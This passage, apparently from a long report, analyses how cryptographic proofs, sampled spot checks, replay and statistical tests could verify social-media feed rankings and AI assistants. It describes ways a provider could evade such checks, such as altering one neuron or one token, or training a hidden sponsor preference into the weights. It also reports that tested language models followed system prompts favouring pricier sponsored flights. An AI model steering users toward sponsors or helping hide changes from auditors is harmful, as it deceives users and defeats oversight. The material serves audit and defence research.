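An auditor can also sample within a proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a whole run of a language model and then proves only some of its layers. It tests this on models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with only one run of the largest. By Wang's formula, an auditor who checks s of L layers at random catches a single altered layer with probability s/L per run. If a provider alters one layer in every run, checking 3 of 12 layers in each of ten runs would catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

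How much work the auditor saves by checking only some layers depends on how the platform cheats. If the platform swaps the whole model, nearly every layer will be wrong, so checking a quarter of the layers catches the swap with about a quarter of the work. If it alters a single layer in 1% of feeds, each check has only a 0.25% chance of catching it. The auditor then needs 1,197 checks instead of the 299 needed with full proofs, so the total work is about the same.

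Wang suggests checking the layers that affect the output most. When half of the layers were checked, this method covered 9.6 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than random selection did. But a provider that can predict which layers will be checked will tamper with the others, so the auditor has to keep the selection secret.

### What random sampling misses

Random checks are good at catching broad changes, such as a secret boost for all paying subscribers, but poor at catching the suppression of one author. Suppose a platform lowers the scores of a journalist's posts, and this changes 2,000 of its billion daily feeds. With 1,000 random checks a day, the chance of catching it is 0.2% on one day and about 52% over a year. The auditor would need about 1.5 million checks to reach 95% in a single day.

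The journalist could improve these odds by triggering checks on their own posts. The auditor would then draw only from feeds in which one of those posts was a candidate. If the platform had wrongly lowered the journalist's post in half of those feeds, five checks would have a 97% chance of catching it.

To sample the right feeds, the auditor needs a complete list of those in which the post was a candidate. The platform would have to commit to an index of posts along with the feed records, and prove that the index is complete. Otherwise it could omit the feeds in which it had lowered the post.

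Triggered checks also need a limit. At $125 per proof, a hostile group could cost the platform hundreds of thousands of dollars by demanding thousands of proofs. A regulator could give each account a few free checks a year, or charge a deposit and refund it if the platform fails the check. If each proof cost a fraction of a cent, almost no limit would be necessary.

The auditor can sample each small community separately. If the platform mistreats every feed in a language that makes up 0.1% of its traffic, uniform sampling needs 2,995 checks, but a single check within that language would reveal it. However, the auditor has to think of the right groups in advance, and a platform could target a group that no auditor has defined.

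### Opening random paths through the computation

The protocol that Anchuri and colleagues published in March 2026 replaces the full proof with a spot check of the computation. The platform commits to the model's weights in advance. When it answers a query, it also commits to the trace, a list of every neuron's value. Both commitments are Merkle roots.

The verifier picks a random output neuron. The platform reveals that neuron's value, the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes the result. The verifier then picks one of those input values at random and repeats the check one layer back, continuing until it reaches the original query.

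Suppose an output neuron multiplies one input by 0.5 and another by 0.25 and adds the results. With inputs of 2 and 4, its value should be 2. A platform that claims 3 will fail the first check unless it also alters the trace, for example by changing the second input from 4 to 8 so that the sum is 3. The 8 must then follow from the previous layer's values, and the verifier has a one-in-two chance of choosing that input to check next.

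Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking single neurons at random. This worked badly because two models given the same input often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer tends to pass. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the query, which the platform cannot alter.

The protocol avoids nearly all the work of a cryptographic proof. The commitment reportedly takes 5.8 milliseconds and the verifier's check 12.44 milliseconds, with a proof of about 3.4 MB. If one commitment covered a whole feed, committing to a billion feeds a day would take 67 machines and cost about $4,000. Sending a proof with every feed would use 3.4 petabytes a day, compared with 3.4 GB for one feed in a million.

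The guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof. It covers a server that honestly runs a different model and commits to that model's trace. In one experiment, the researchers trained two copies of an image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. The test could distinguish the two classifiers even on 3,522 pictures of dogs, which both had learned to recognize. Tests on Llama 2 also succeeded. The researchers then tried to forge traces in three ways, and none of the forgeries passed on any of the millions of paths they examined.

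A more sophisticated forgery might pass. If a platform alters one neuron in a layer of N neurons, a single random path misses the change with probability at least 1 − 1/N. In a layer of 4,096, the verifier would need about 12,270 paths to catch it with 95% probability. This matters for feeds because a platform that wants to bury one post only has to slightly change one prediction. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem. Their argument does cover arbitrary cheating for a model that answers only yes or no, since the only possible false answer is the opposite one.

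The protocol also reveals part of the model. Checking a path exposes all the incoming weights of every neuron on it, which is 4,096 weights per neuron if the previous layer has 4,096 neurons. If the verifier chose paths uniformly, about 36,000 paths would expose every weight leading into a layer of that size. At 1,000 checks a day with one path each, that would take just over a month. A platform could accept this if the verifier were an auditor bound to secrecy, or if the platform replaced the model every few days. It could not offer the protocol to the public if it wanted to keep the model secret.

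### Replay and dispute resolution

In the simplest spot check, an auditor who holds the committed model, the inputs and the feed's record reruns the model and compares the resulting order with the record. Replaying a feed takes about as much computation as ranking it did, so 1,000 replays a day would cost almost nothing. Most of the expense comes from running the platform's whole service with repeatable arithmetic and storing every feed's inputs until the auditor has chosen which feeds to check.

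If the auditor gets a different order, refereed delegation can settle who is right without a second full replay, as long as at least one of the two parties is honest. Suppose the platform and the auditor each commit to the state of the computation after every one of a million steps. The referee compares their states at the halfway point to learn which half contains the first disagreement, then repeats the comparison within that half. After 20 comparisons, the referee has found the first step where the two diverge and recomputes only that step.

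Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, use the same idea. They accept results by default and check them only if someone objects, so engineers call the approach optimistic. Anchuri and colleagues adapt this approach to neural networks.

*VeriLLM* (2025) combines replay with several of the other methods. The provider commits to the values that pass between a language model's layers and publishes the Merkle roots on a blockchain. A verifiable random function, which outputs a random number with a proof that nobody tampered with it, picks the positions to check. Any verifier can rerun those positions and challenge a mismatch with a Merkle proof, and the design needs only one verifier to be honest. The parties use a zero-knowledge proof only if they still disagree, so an honest provider almost never has to produce one.

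On a feed, that verifier would need access to users' reading histories and to the live model, so few people could fill the role. X could admit a few accredited auditors, or have an independent host run the replay software in a protected processor. Creators could not replay other people's feeds, so the platform would still have to answer their challenges with zero-knowledge proofs.

Replay also comes too late to undo the harm. A blockchain can hold back a payment until the time for objections has passed, but users have already read the feed by the time an auditor checks it. Sampled checks therefore work only as a deterrent, and the penalty has to exceed what the platform could gain before an auditor catches it. At 1,000 checks a day, an auditor would probably catch a deviation in 1% of feeds in less than a day, but could take more than a year to catch the suppression of the journalist.

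## What a valid ranking proof leaves out

Suppose X sends a user the feed from the two-post example, B and then A, with a valid proof that the committed model and formula put the posts in that order. The user also follows the author of post C, which would have scored 0.30 and come first, but C is not in the feed. The proof is still valid because it covers only the candidates that X gave the ranker. It would also be valid if X had falsified the data about the user or shown a different list on the screen. X would need further evidence to rule out each of these.

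### Posts that never reach the ranker

Some of X's candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. X can prove that it left none of them out by keeping all recent posts in a Merkle tree sorted by author and time. Suppose C's author is number 7, and part of the tree reads:

```
leaf 81   author 6, posted 14:20
leaf 82   author 7, posted 09:05
leaf 83   author 7, posted 11:40
leaf 84   author 8, posted 07:15
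```

X opens these four consecutive leaves to show that author 7 has exactly two recent posts. It also has to prove that the whole tree is sorted, because otherwise the tree could contain a third post elsewhere. If X left C out of the tree, C's author could expose this with the signed receipt X issued when it accepted the post. X would also have to prove that a committed rule required the removal of each post its filters removed.

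The other candidates come from a search of the whole platform. Comparing the user with every post would take too long, so large services often link similar posts in a graph and walk from one to the next towards the best match. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) proved such a search over a million items in 0.8 seconds and over 100 million in 2.0 seconds. The proof for the smaller search is 16.5 KB and takes 40 milliseconds to check. Proving time depends on the length of the walk rather than the number of items, because the system preprocesses the committed graph.

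This proof covers the graph, which may not represent the posts fairly. If X builds a graph with no links to C, even a correctly run search will never find C. X would therefore also have to prove that it built the graph by a declared procedure from a complete list of posts, and repeat the preprocessing as new posts arrived.

A user's app could instead rerun part of the search. In the simplest version, the server sends the app every item the search examined, which took 77.61 MB in one test. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this data with short commitments and cuts transfer time by up to 99.2%. But its design assumes that an honest data owner signed the index and that only the cloud company running the search might cheat. On X, the same company would sign the index and run the search, so its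 signature would show only that it had approved its own index.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu et al., 2026) generates proofs for a different kind of search, and only when someone challenges a result. Its proofs do not cover which index is current, how the provider computed the query, or what happens if the provider refuses to produce one. A transparency log can identify the current index, and an auditor can count a refusal as a failed check. The query is harder to check because a platform computes it from the user's history.

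### False data about users and posts

Suppose a user has liked twenty posts about a strike, and X omits those likes from the history it gives the model. The search and the ranker would both still work as declared, but the user would probably see fewer posts about the strike. Outsiders could not detect the omission by reproducing the calculation, because the user's history is private. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) cites such private data as one reason researchers cannot replicate X's rankings.

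A signed event log would prevent the omission. The user's app would sign each like, reply or block, as suggested for training data, and would also number each event and include a hash of the previous one. X would then have to prove that the model's input came from an unbroken chain ending with the user's latest event, which the app knows. X could still use only the most recent 500 events, but the committed files would have to include that rule.

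Users cannot sign data about other people's posts, such as a label marking an author as a spammer. If a classifier produced the label, X can commit to the classifier and prove its output. If a moderator applied it, X can log the time and the rule, and send the author a receipt. The author could then check that X used the same label in its ranking proofs. X's tool for downloading labels doesn't yet provide such receipts. Even with receipts, nobody could prove cryptographically that the moderator applied the rule correctly.

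Experiment settings are inputs too. If X assigns users to tests by hashing the account number with the test's name, a user's app can repeat the calculation, but X still chooses the name. To put a particular journalist into a test that covers 1% of users, X would have to try about 100 names. To put three journalists into the same test, it would have to try about a million, which a computer can do in seconds. X could prevent this by registering each test in advance and adding to the hash a number that a public beacon publishes afterwards. An auditor would also need to see who is eligible, because X could define a test so narrowly that only a few accounts qualify.

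### Between the ranker and the screen

After ranking, X inserts advertisements. An app could remove every item marked as an advertisement and check that the remaining posts are in the proven order. But X's advertising module may also move ordinary posts, so X would have to commit to the module's rules and prove that it followed them. Unmarked advertising is harder to detect. X could commit to a list of all paid posts, and advertisers could check that their campaigns were on it, but a company that had paid for secret promotion would have no reason to report that its campaign was missing from the list.

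X could also prove one feed and display another. An independent browser extension could detect this by comparing the two. The extension should also keep a receipt, signed by X, with the order of the posts, the version of the system and a hash of the inputs. If X later put a different record of the same feed into its public tree, the user could show both to an auditor, and X could not claim that the user had misremembered the feed. A receipt for 50 posts takes about 560 bytes, so someone who loads 30 feeds a day would collect only about 6 MB a year.

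### Finding out which stage kept a post out

Outsiders can sometimes detect unequal treatment without any of this evidence. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text in 250 custom feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network. In a third of 64,853 matched sets, a feed returned one copy but not another. Authors whose posts a feed had never returned before did worse, by about as much as a drop from fifth place to seventh. The study used only the feeds' outputs, so it could not identify which stage caused the difference.

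Even someone with access to every stage may find the cause hard to identify, because retrieval systems overlap. In September 2026, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, presented a way to investigate a single inclusion or exclusion:

1. The reviewer names the disputed result, the controls under suspicion and the change allowed for each, such as turning off one retrieval route.
2. The system replays the request with every combination of controls on and off. After each change it recomputes all the later stages. Nine controls give 512 combinations, and ten give 1,024.
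3. For each control, the audit looks for the smallest set of other changes that leaves the result the same but makes this control decisive. If it finds one, the control counts as responsible.

In one example, the researchers investigated why *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's ten recommended films. Nine routes each proposed up to 200 films, a merging step kept the best 200 overall, and a ranker ordered those. Seven routes had proposed *Mary Poppins*, and the ranker put it 15th. The SimpleX-I2I route had not proposed it, and turning off that route alone did not change the result. The film was also still missing when three other routes were off. But when the researchers turned off all four, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting competing films, which pushed *Mary Poppins* out at the merging step.

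Li and colleagues applied the method to 258,809 incidents from film ratings, beauty product reviews and online shopping records. Each incident concerned an item that the user later bought, reviewed or rated highly. They found at least one responsible control in 4.24% to 16.24% of incidents, depending on the dataset and how the system merged its candidates. Turning off one control at a time recovered only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible control-incident pairs.

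That result overstates the weakness of simple tests, because many of the pairs they missed were minor contributors. If seven routes propose the same film, turning off any one of them changes nothing, yet each can count as responsible once the others are off. The method grades responsibility as 1 / (1 + the number of other changes needed), so SimpleX-I2I, which needs three, scores a quarter. The average grade in the experiments was between 0.15 and 0.27. For 89.8% to 97.6% of the excluded items, no combination of the controls would have brought the item into the top ten. The researchers also built these systems from public data and a published design, so the percentages may differ on a real platform.

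The *Mary Poppins* case still shows why proving one stage is not enough. A proof for the ranker would correctly show that the film ranked 15th, and a proof for SimpleX-I2I would show that this route had not proposed it. Neither would show that SimpleX-I2I could affect the film's rank. A platform should therefore link its proofs by proving that the list each stage outputs is the list the next stage receives. Linked proofs would establish that the declared pipeline excluded the film. To learn why, an auditor would need the right to rerun that pipeline with parts turned off.

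To show that a control was responsible, the platform needs to prove only two such reruns, one just before the decisive change and one just after. This would cost $250 at the earlier estimate of $125 per feed. Showing that a control was not responsible may require proving all 512 reruns, which would cost $64,000. X could avoid most of this work by proving each post's score once and reusing it.

The choice of pipeline also affects which component gets blamed. When Li and colleagues changed how the system merged its candidates, the result changed in only 0.31% to 2.39% of incidents. But among items that both versions excluded, 21% to 54% of the findings about which component was responsible appeared under only one version. An auditor who replays an approximate copy of a platform's system could therefore reproduce nearly every feed and still blame the wrong component.

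### A formula that works exactly as declared

Post B ranks above post A because the model predicts more replies to it. The formula gives the same points for an angry reply as for a friendly one. If people often reply to posts they dislike, X could follow its formula exactly and still fill their feeds with such posts.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026) looked for this problem in data from 715 active X users in the United States, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, the participants installed a browser extension that collected both their feed of posts from accounts they followed and the "For You" feed that X's algorithm selects. They also stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance. A language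 model trained on human judgments then labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that X would promote a post from a followed account. They compared these estimates with each participant's ranking of the 19 values, using a correlation that is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Participants mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.302. For the posts X promoted, the correlation was −0.150. X tended to promote posts about security, tradition and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and dependability.

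| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts users thought X promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a second, preregistered study, the figure for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the evidence for misalignment is much stronger for Democrats.

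Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. Democrats may argue with posts they oppose, and X's model may learn to show them more such posts because the formula weights replies heavily. The data on users' own behaviour are too thin to settle this, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and the researchers call for a causal test. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Epstein says that X might have more right-wing content, or that supporters of the two parties might react differently to posts they dislike.

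Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement.

The study has other limits. It measured promotion only among posts from followed accounts, although the "For You" feed also includes strangers' posts. X has since replaced the ranking system that was running in 2024. People may also want to read some posts that conflict with their values, so a negative correlation does not prove they were dissatisfied. The result counts against a platform that promises to show people what they care about, but not against one that promises only engagement.

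X has offered little to support its side of the argument. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, made his remark about a boost for friends' posts in response to this study. Such a boost might favour conversations between friends over arguments with strangers, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it.

A platform could also declare a different objective, such as ranking posts by values its users choose. In the 2025 paper *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, participants reordered their X feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order did not correlate with X's original order. A platform could prove that it ranked by such choices, but the proof would not show that people were happier with the result.

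### What behavioural audits can and cannot establish

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether a feed changes people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia reports 4,965 participants. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Because assignment was random, the researchers could attribute the shift to the feed rather than to the kind of person who chooses it.

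Experimenters can also change a feed without the platform's help. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, describes a browser extension that reordered posts on X. Slightly changing how much hostile political content people saw affected their feelings about opposing parties within days. Another randomized experiment, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users about the posts they were shown and found that they did not prefer the political tweets that engagement-based ranking had selected.

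These studies measure average effects on people, which no scoring proof can do, but none of them could establish whether X had followed its formula. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the formula, the model, the choice of candidates or an undeclared boost could have shifted opinions and produced the same result. A scoring proof could rule out the undeclared boost for a particular feed, whether or not that feed was good for its reader.

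Receipts would make the two kinds of evidence more useful together. If each participant's extension had saved the version number of every feed, researchers could have tied their results to particular versions of X's system and repeated the measurement after each major change. A platform could also let auditors study its A/B tests. If it committed to the test groups in advance, the auditors would know that it had not moved users between groups after seeing the results.

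### When cheaper checking makes recommendations worse

Better checks can also change what a platform chooses to do. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, October 2026) models a platform that recommends either a safe product or a risky one that earns it more money. The platform knows whether the risky product is good, and each consumer can find out by spending some time or effort. "Verification" here means checking the product, not the algorithm.

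Consumers who check a recommended product will reject it if it is bad, so the platform profits from a false recommendation only when consumers accept it without checking. But each additional false recommendation gives them more reason to check.

If the platform decides case by case, making checking easier never increases false recommendations. Suppose the platform earns $4 when someone accepts the risky product and $1 when someone accepts the safe one. It gains from recommending bad products as long as more than a quarter of consumers accept them without checking, because a quarter of $4 is $1. When checking becomes easier, more people check, and the platform has to recommend fewer bad products to bring the share who accept without checking back up to a quarter.

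The result can reverse if the platform commits to a policy in advance. In one of Gao and Ma's examples, 60% of consumers are sophisticated, and checking costs the other 40% twenty times as much on average. When the cost of checking falls by a quarter for everyone, the share of bad products that the platform recommends rises from about 79% to 96%. More of the sophisticated consumers now check regardless of the platform's policy, so it gains less by keeping its standards high for them. Those who still accept recommendations unchecked are mostly people who hardly react to lower standards.

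This reversal depends on how readily people who accept recommendations without checking start to check when the expected harm rises. Suppose the harm rises by 1%. Easier checking makes recommendations worse if the percentage of these people who start checking in response gets smaller as the harm grows relative to the effort of checking. This can happen when a population mixes experts and novices, or when a few people find checking extremely hard. The condition is exact when the effort of checking falls by the same percentage for everyone and the platform earns nothing from the safe product. If it does earn something, the percentage who start checking has to fall more steeply.

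The platform can also change its policy abruptly. When 70% of consumers are sophisticated, a small fall in the cost of checking makes the platform jump from recommending 39% of bad products to 92%, and consumers' overall welfare falls by 6%. If checking became almost free, however, consumers would benefit even if the platform still recommended most bad products, because nearly everyone would check and reject them.

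Ranking proofs could supply the commitment that this model requires, because a platform could use them to show that it was following its announced policy. At any given cost of checking, consumers in Gao and Ma's model do at least as well when the platform can commit, because it then recommends no more bad products than it would otherwise. The danger is that tools such as review aggregators could later make products easier to check, and the platform could respond by announcing a lower standard. Every ranking proof would still be valid if the platform followed the new policy exactly.

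## Assistants: proving the model, the instructions and the reward

When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it promised in *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) that they would not influence answers, which are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". X's declared objective is a list of weights, so an outsider who has the predictions can calculate which post should come first, but OpenAI's declared objective is not specific enough to calculate which answer ChatGPT should give.

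### Where an assistant's objective comes from

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampling rule picks one. Nothing in this calculation awards points for helpfulness, so a proof that the calculation was correct has no declared formula to refer to. Whatever makes the assistant helpful comes from several other places:

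- **Training data.** The model learns from a huge collection of text and from sample conversations.
- **A reward model.** This second model scores answers during training. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.
- **A written policy.** It describes how the assistant should behave and guides whoever writes the sample conversations or judges the answers.
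- **A system prompt.** The provider places these instructions ahead of the user's message, usually without showing them to the user.

The system prompt is the easiest of these to change, because a new one requires no training. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, using a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternatives. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

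Those models are now about a year old. In a replication on twelve models, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that users could remove the effect by adding a thirty-token instruction, although this does not work for harmful sponsored products. Users who can't see the system prompt also have little reason to add the instruction.

### What a provider could declare and prove

| Declaration | What the provider commits to | Possible evidence |
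|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | The model's weights and number format | A proof or attestation for each answer, or for a random few |
| Which instructions it receives | The system prompt | The same proof, with the prompt kept hidden |
| No sponsor instructions reach it | The prompt and the rules for building the rest of the input | An auditor's reading of the prompt, and a proof that nothing else entered |
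| Which reward model shaped it | The reward model's weights and the training examples | Proofs of the scores and of the training |
| How it ranks products or sources | A formula with weights | A scoring proof, as for a feed |

Song's prototype, FlashProve-Next, covers the first two rows together. The provider publishes one identifier that commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The prompt has its own part of the commitment, so the provider can change it without committing to the weights again. The identifier still changes, so users can see that something is different. The provider pads the prompt to a fixed length so that the size of the proof does not reveal the prompt's length. As in attestation, a fresh random number from the user's software prevents the provider from reusing an old answer.

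A protected processor could sign a similar record with much less computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the signature covers the system prompt, the committed inputs, the model and the output.

The last row needs a more exact declaration than OpenAI has given. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, it described its results as "ranked purely on relevance to the user" and unaffected by merchants' fees. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT chose between merchants selling the same product based on availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was a primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. A merchant that used the paid checkout could therefore gain an advantage even if the fee was not used in the ranking.

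OpenAI has since moved away from that first version of Instant Checkout. In its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI states that its partnerships do not influence product results. At the start of another version of the page, it states only that the results are not advertisements. An auditor would need a dated declaration of its objective, with weights, before anything could be proved.

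Ansari examined documents dated 22 May 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that none of them offered zero-knowledge proofs of their answers. In the resulting taxonomy, published in September, Ansari rates zkML "Requires R&D", a category for methods roughly five to ten years away. Ansari rates attested hardware "near-term", meaning two to three years away, because cloud companies already run it but do not offer it through these models' interfaces. Anthropic and Google do sign blocks of their models' reasoning, but only so that their own servers can recognize those blocks later.

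Ansari gave the low rating because proofs take orders of magnitude too much computation. This is a fair objection to proving every answer, since even FlashProve takes far longer than running the model. The objection is much weaker when only one answer in a million is proved, so five to ten years looks pessimistic for sampled checks. Both FlashProve and Song's system, which appeared in November, are research prototypes.

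### Testing for a substituted model without the provider's help

Without proofs, outsiders can look for statistical signs that a provider has switched models. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where many companies serve the same open model, and one of them secretly sends a tenth of its requests to something cheaper. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a separate copy of the claimed model to score each answer:

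z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it, and the surprise of an answer is the sum over its tokens. An answer from another model tends to contain tokens that are unlikely under the claimed model in that context, which raises z.

Honest providers also differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how often the sampling rule picks less likely tokens. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

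API-TAIL had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% across 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees per audit. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

This test requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed assistant such as ChatGPT. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, instead identify a model by which tools it calls. Their test detected when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs they tried, but it wrongly flagged honest providers 7% of the time when those providers had added a system prompt.

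Tests of this kind still need reference answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, takes them from the makers' official services. That works against a dishonest reseller, but not if the maker switches the model behind its official service. Other methods can detect that a service has changed since an earlier date, but can't identify the model it now runs. The study also cites GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

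A provider willing to cooperate could offer better evidence with little overhead. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a check that adds about 1% to Llama 2's response time and has a detection rate of 96%. The check does not prove that the whole computation was correct.

### A shopping assistant that declares its independence

Suppose a shopping assistant's provider declares that payments do not affect its recommendations. A user asks for headphones, and the assistant recommends pair B over pair A. The provider could prove this statement:

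```
public    commitments to the model, system prompt and catalogue
          the sampling rule and the conversation
private   the weights, the system prompt, the random strings
claim     the committed model, given the committed prompt, the
          catalogue entries and the conversation, produced this
          answer under the sampling rule
```

If the provider had added "favour B" to the prompt for this user, the prompt would no longer match its commitment. An auditor could read the committed prompt once and certify that it contains no sponsor instruction, and that certification would cover every answer that uses the prompt. Searching the prompt for advertisers' names would be less reliable, because a prompt can favour B without naming it, for instance by telling the assistant to value the one feature in which B excels.

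The auditor would have to check the rest of the input too. A catalogue field called "priority" or a search result could carry the same information as a sponsor instruction. Song's proof shows which tool results entered the computation, but not whether they are true.

A sampled proof can also miss a small change that alters an assistant's recommendation. By default, FlashProve-Next checks 105 randomly chosen tokens of the answer against the sampling rule, and it guarantees only that fewer than half of all the tokens break that rule. To change a recommendation, a provider may need to alter just one token, the first of the product's name. The committed model would then probably complete the name and write reasons to match, and those later tokens would all obey the rule. In a 200-token answer, 105 random checks would miss the altered token about half the time, and the provider could try again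 after a failure. Song lists such small changes as outside the system's scope. A shopping assistant would therefore need a proof that covers every token, like the one Solberg's Sable produces for models with public weights.

### Preferences in the weights and in the questions

Even a complete proof would not reveal a preference that the provider had trained into the model. Before committing to the weights, the provider could fine-tune the model on 5,000 invented conversations in which the assistant always recommends B. The committed model would then recommend B with no trace of the sponsor in the prompt or catalogue, and every proof of inference would still be valid.

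To rule this out, the provider would have to prove how it trained the model and let an auditor inspect the training examples. A dated commitment to the weights would also help. If the provider committed to them in a transparency log in March, a sponsorship contract negotiated in June cannot have shaped them, but a sponsor that had been paying for years could still have influenced them.

An auditor could also test the committed model with pairs of conversations that are identical except that the brand names of A and B are swapped. The recommendation should follow the product's features, not its name. A sample of 4,612 random pairs would be enough, by the earlier sampling formula, to estimate how often it follows the name to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. But a bias towards B's name would not prove that anyone had paid for it, because the model's training data may have contained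 more praise of that brand.

Such a test should also use the version of the assistant that shoppers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier studies instead sent their own queries through APIs.

A sponsor can also influence the questions an assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones and three features, each scored out of 10:

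| | First feature | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

B's sponsor benefits if the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about the first feature and least about battery life will truthfully answer "comfort". A separate recommender, which has no information about the sponsorship, then chooses B. On Li's scale, B is worth 0.525 to this user, less than A's 0.760.

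Across 40 test cases, telling the questioner to ask one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. Telling it only that the platform would benefit from the sale changed no choices. The result shows that the provider would have to commit to the instructions of every model in the conversation, because a proof for the recommender alone would pass even if the questioner had been told to ask one-sided questions. The test was small and its shoppers were simulated, so it does not show that real assistants do this.

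### Proving a reward model's scores

A declaration about training would have to cover the reward model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that scores an answer and supplies a proof of the score. The provider first registers a commitment to the reward model's weights, the rules for rounding numbers, and the version of the checking software. Each request then gets an identifier, which is a hash of the requester, the prompt, the answer, a random number and the applicable policy.

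The proof covers every layer of the reward model, through the final step that multiplies the last token's internal values by a list of weights to produce the score. An auditor can confirm, without seeing the prompt, the answer or the full set of weights, that the committed model produced the score. The auditor does see some values computed from the weights, so the check is not fully zero-knowledge.

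Unless the score is linked to its request, a valid proof could support the wrong claim. A provider might, for example, attach one answer's high score to a different answer. Liao and colleagues altered finished proof packages in thirteen ways, and the full check rejected all of them at each of three model sizes. They also tested a generic proof of inference on two small models, and it remained valid after six kinds of substitution, including a different request or model commitment.

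The times below are for one score on a 192-core server with an A100 GPU. The last column gives the share of 200 answer pairs that the ordinary model and the rounded model used for the proof ranked the same way.

| Reward model | Tokens | Total time | Linking the proof to the weights | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 256 | 49.8 s | 37.9 s | 97.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,024 | 94.3 s | 55.4 s | 93.5% |
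| 3 billion | 512 | 122.9 s | 94.3 s | 97.5% |
| 8 billion | 512 | 206.1 s | 154.6 s | 96% |

An auditor needs 1.9 to 5.1 seconds to check a score. The provider can also record a summary on a blockchain, using about 217,000 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation), but that summary proves only some of the checks.

The proof begins after the service has turned the text into numbers, so it does not show that those numbers came from the text named in the request. A dishonest provider could put the hash of one answer in the identifier and feed the reward model the numbers for another. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their implementation.

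Rounding also matters, because the rounded and ordinary versions of the reward model in the second row of the table rank one pair in fifteen differently. A developer that trained its assistant with the ordinary version would therefore be proving scores from a slightly different reward than the one it trained on. As with a feed, using the rounded version throughout would avoid this.

Proving every score in a training run would take far too long. At 206.1 seconds per proof, one machine would need about six and a half years to prove a million scores. Proving a random sample of 299 would take 17 hours and give a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1% of all the scores. The developer would still need a proof of training to show that it had used the genuine scores to adjust the assistant.

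### What the assistant does in new situations

Even with all those proofs, the reward would score only the answers that the assistant gave during training. Suppose one possible assistant recommends the product that best suits the user, and another recommends the product with the best reviews. If the same product came first on both counts in all 1,000 training conversations, the two assistants would give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the reward would not determine which one training produced.

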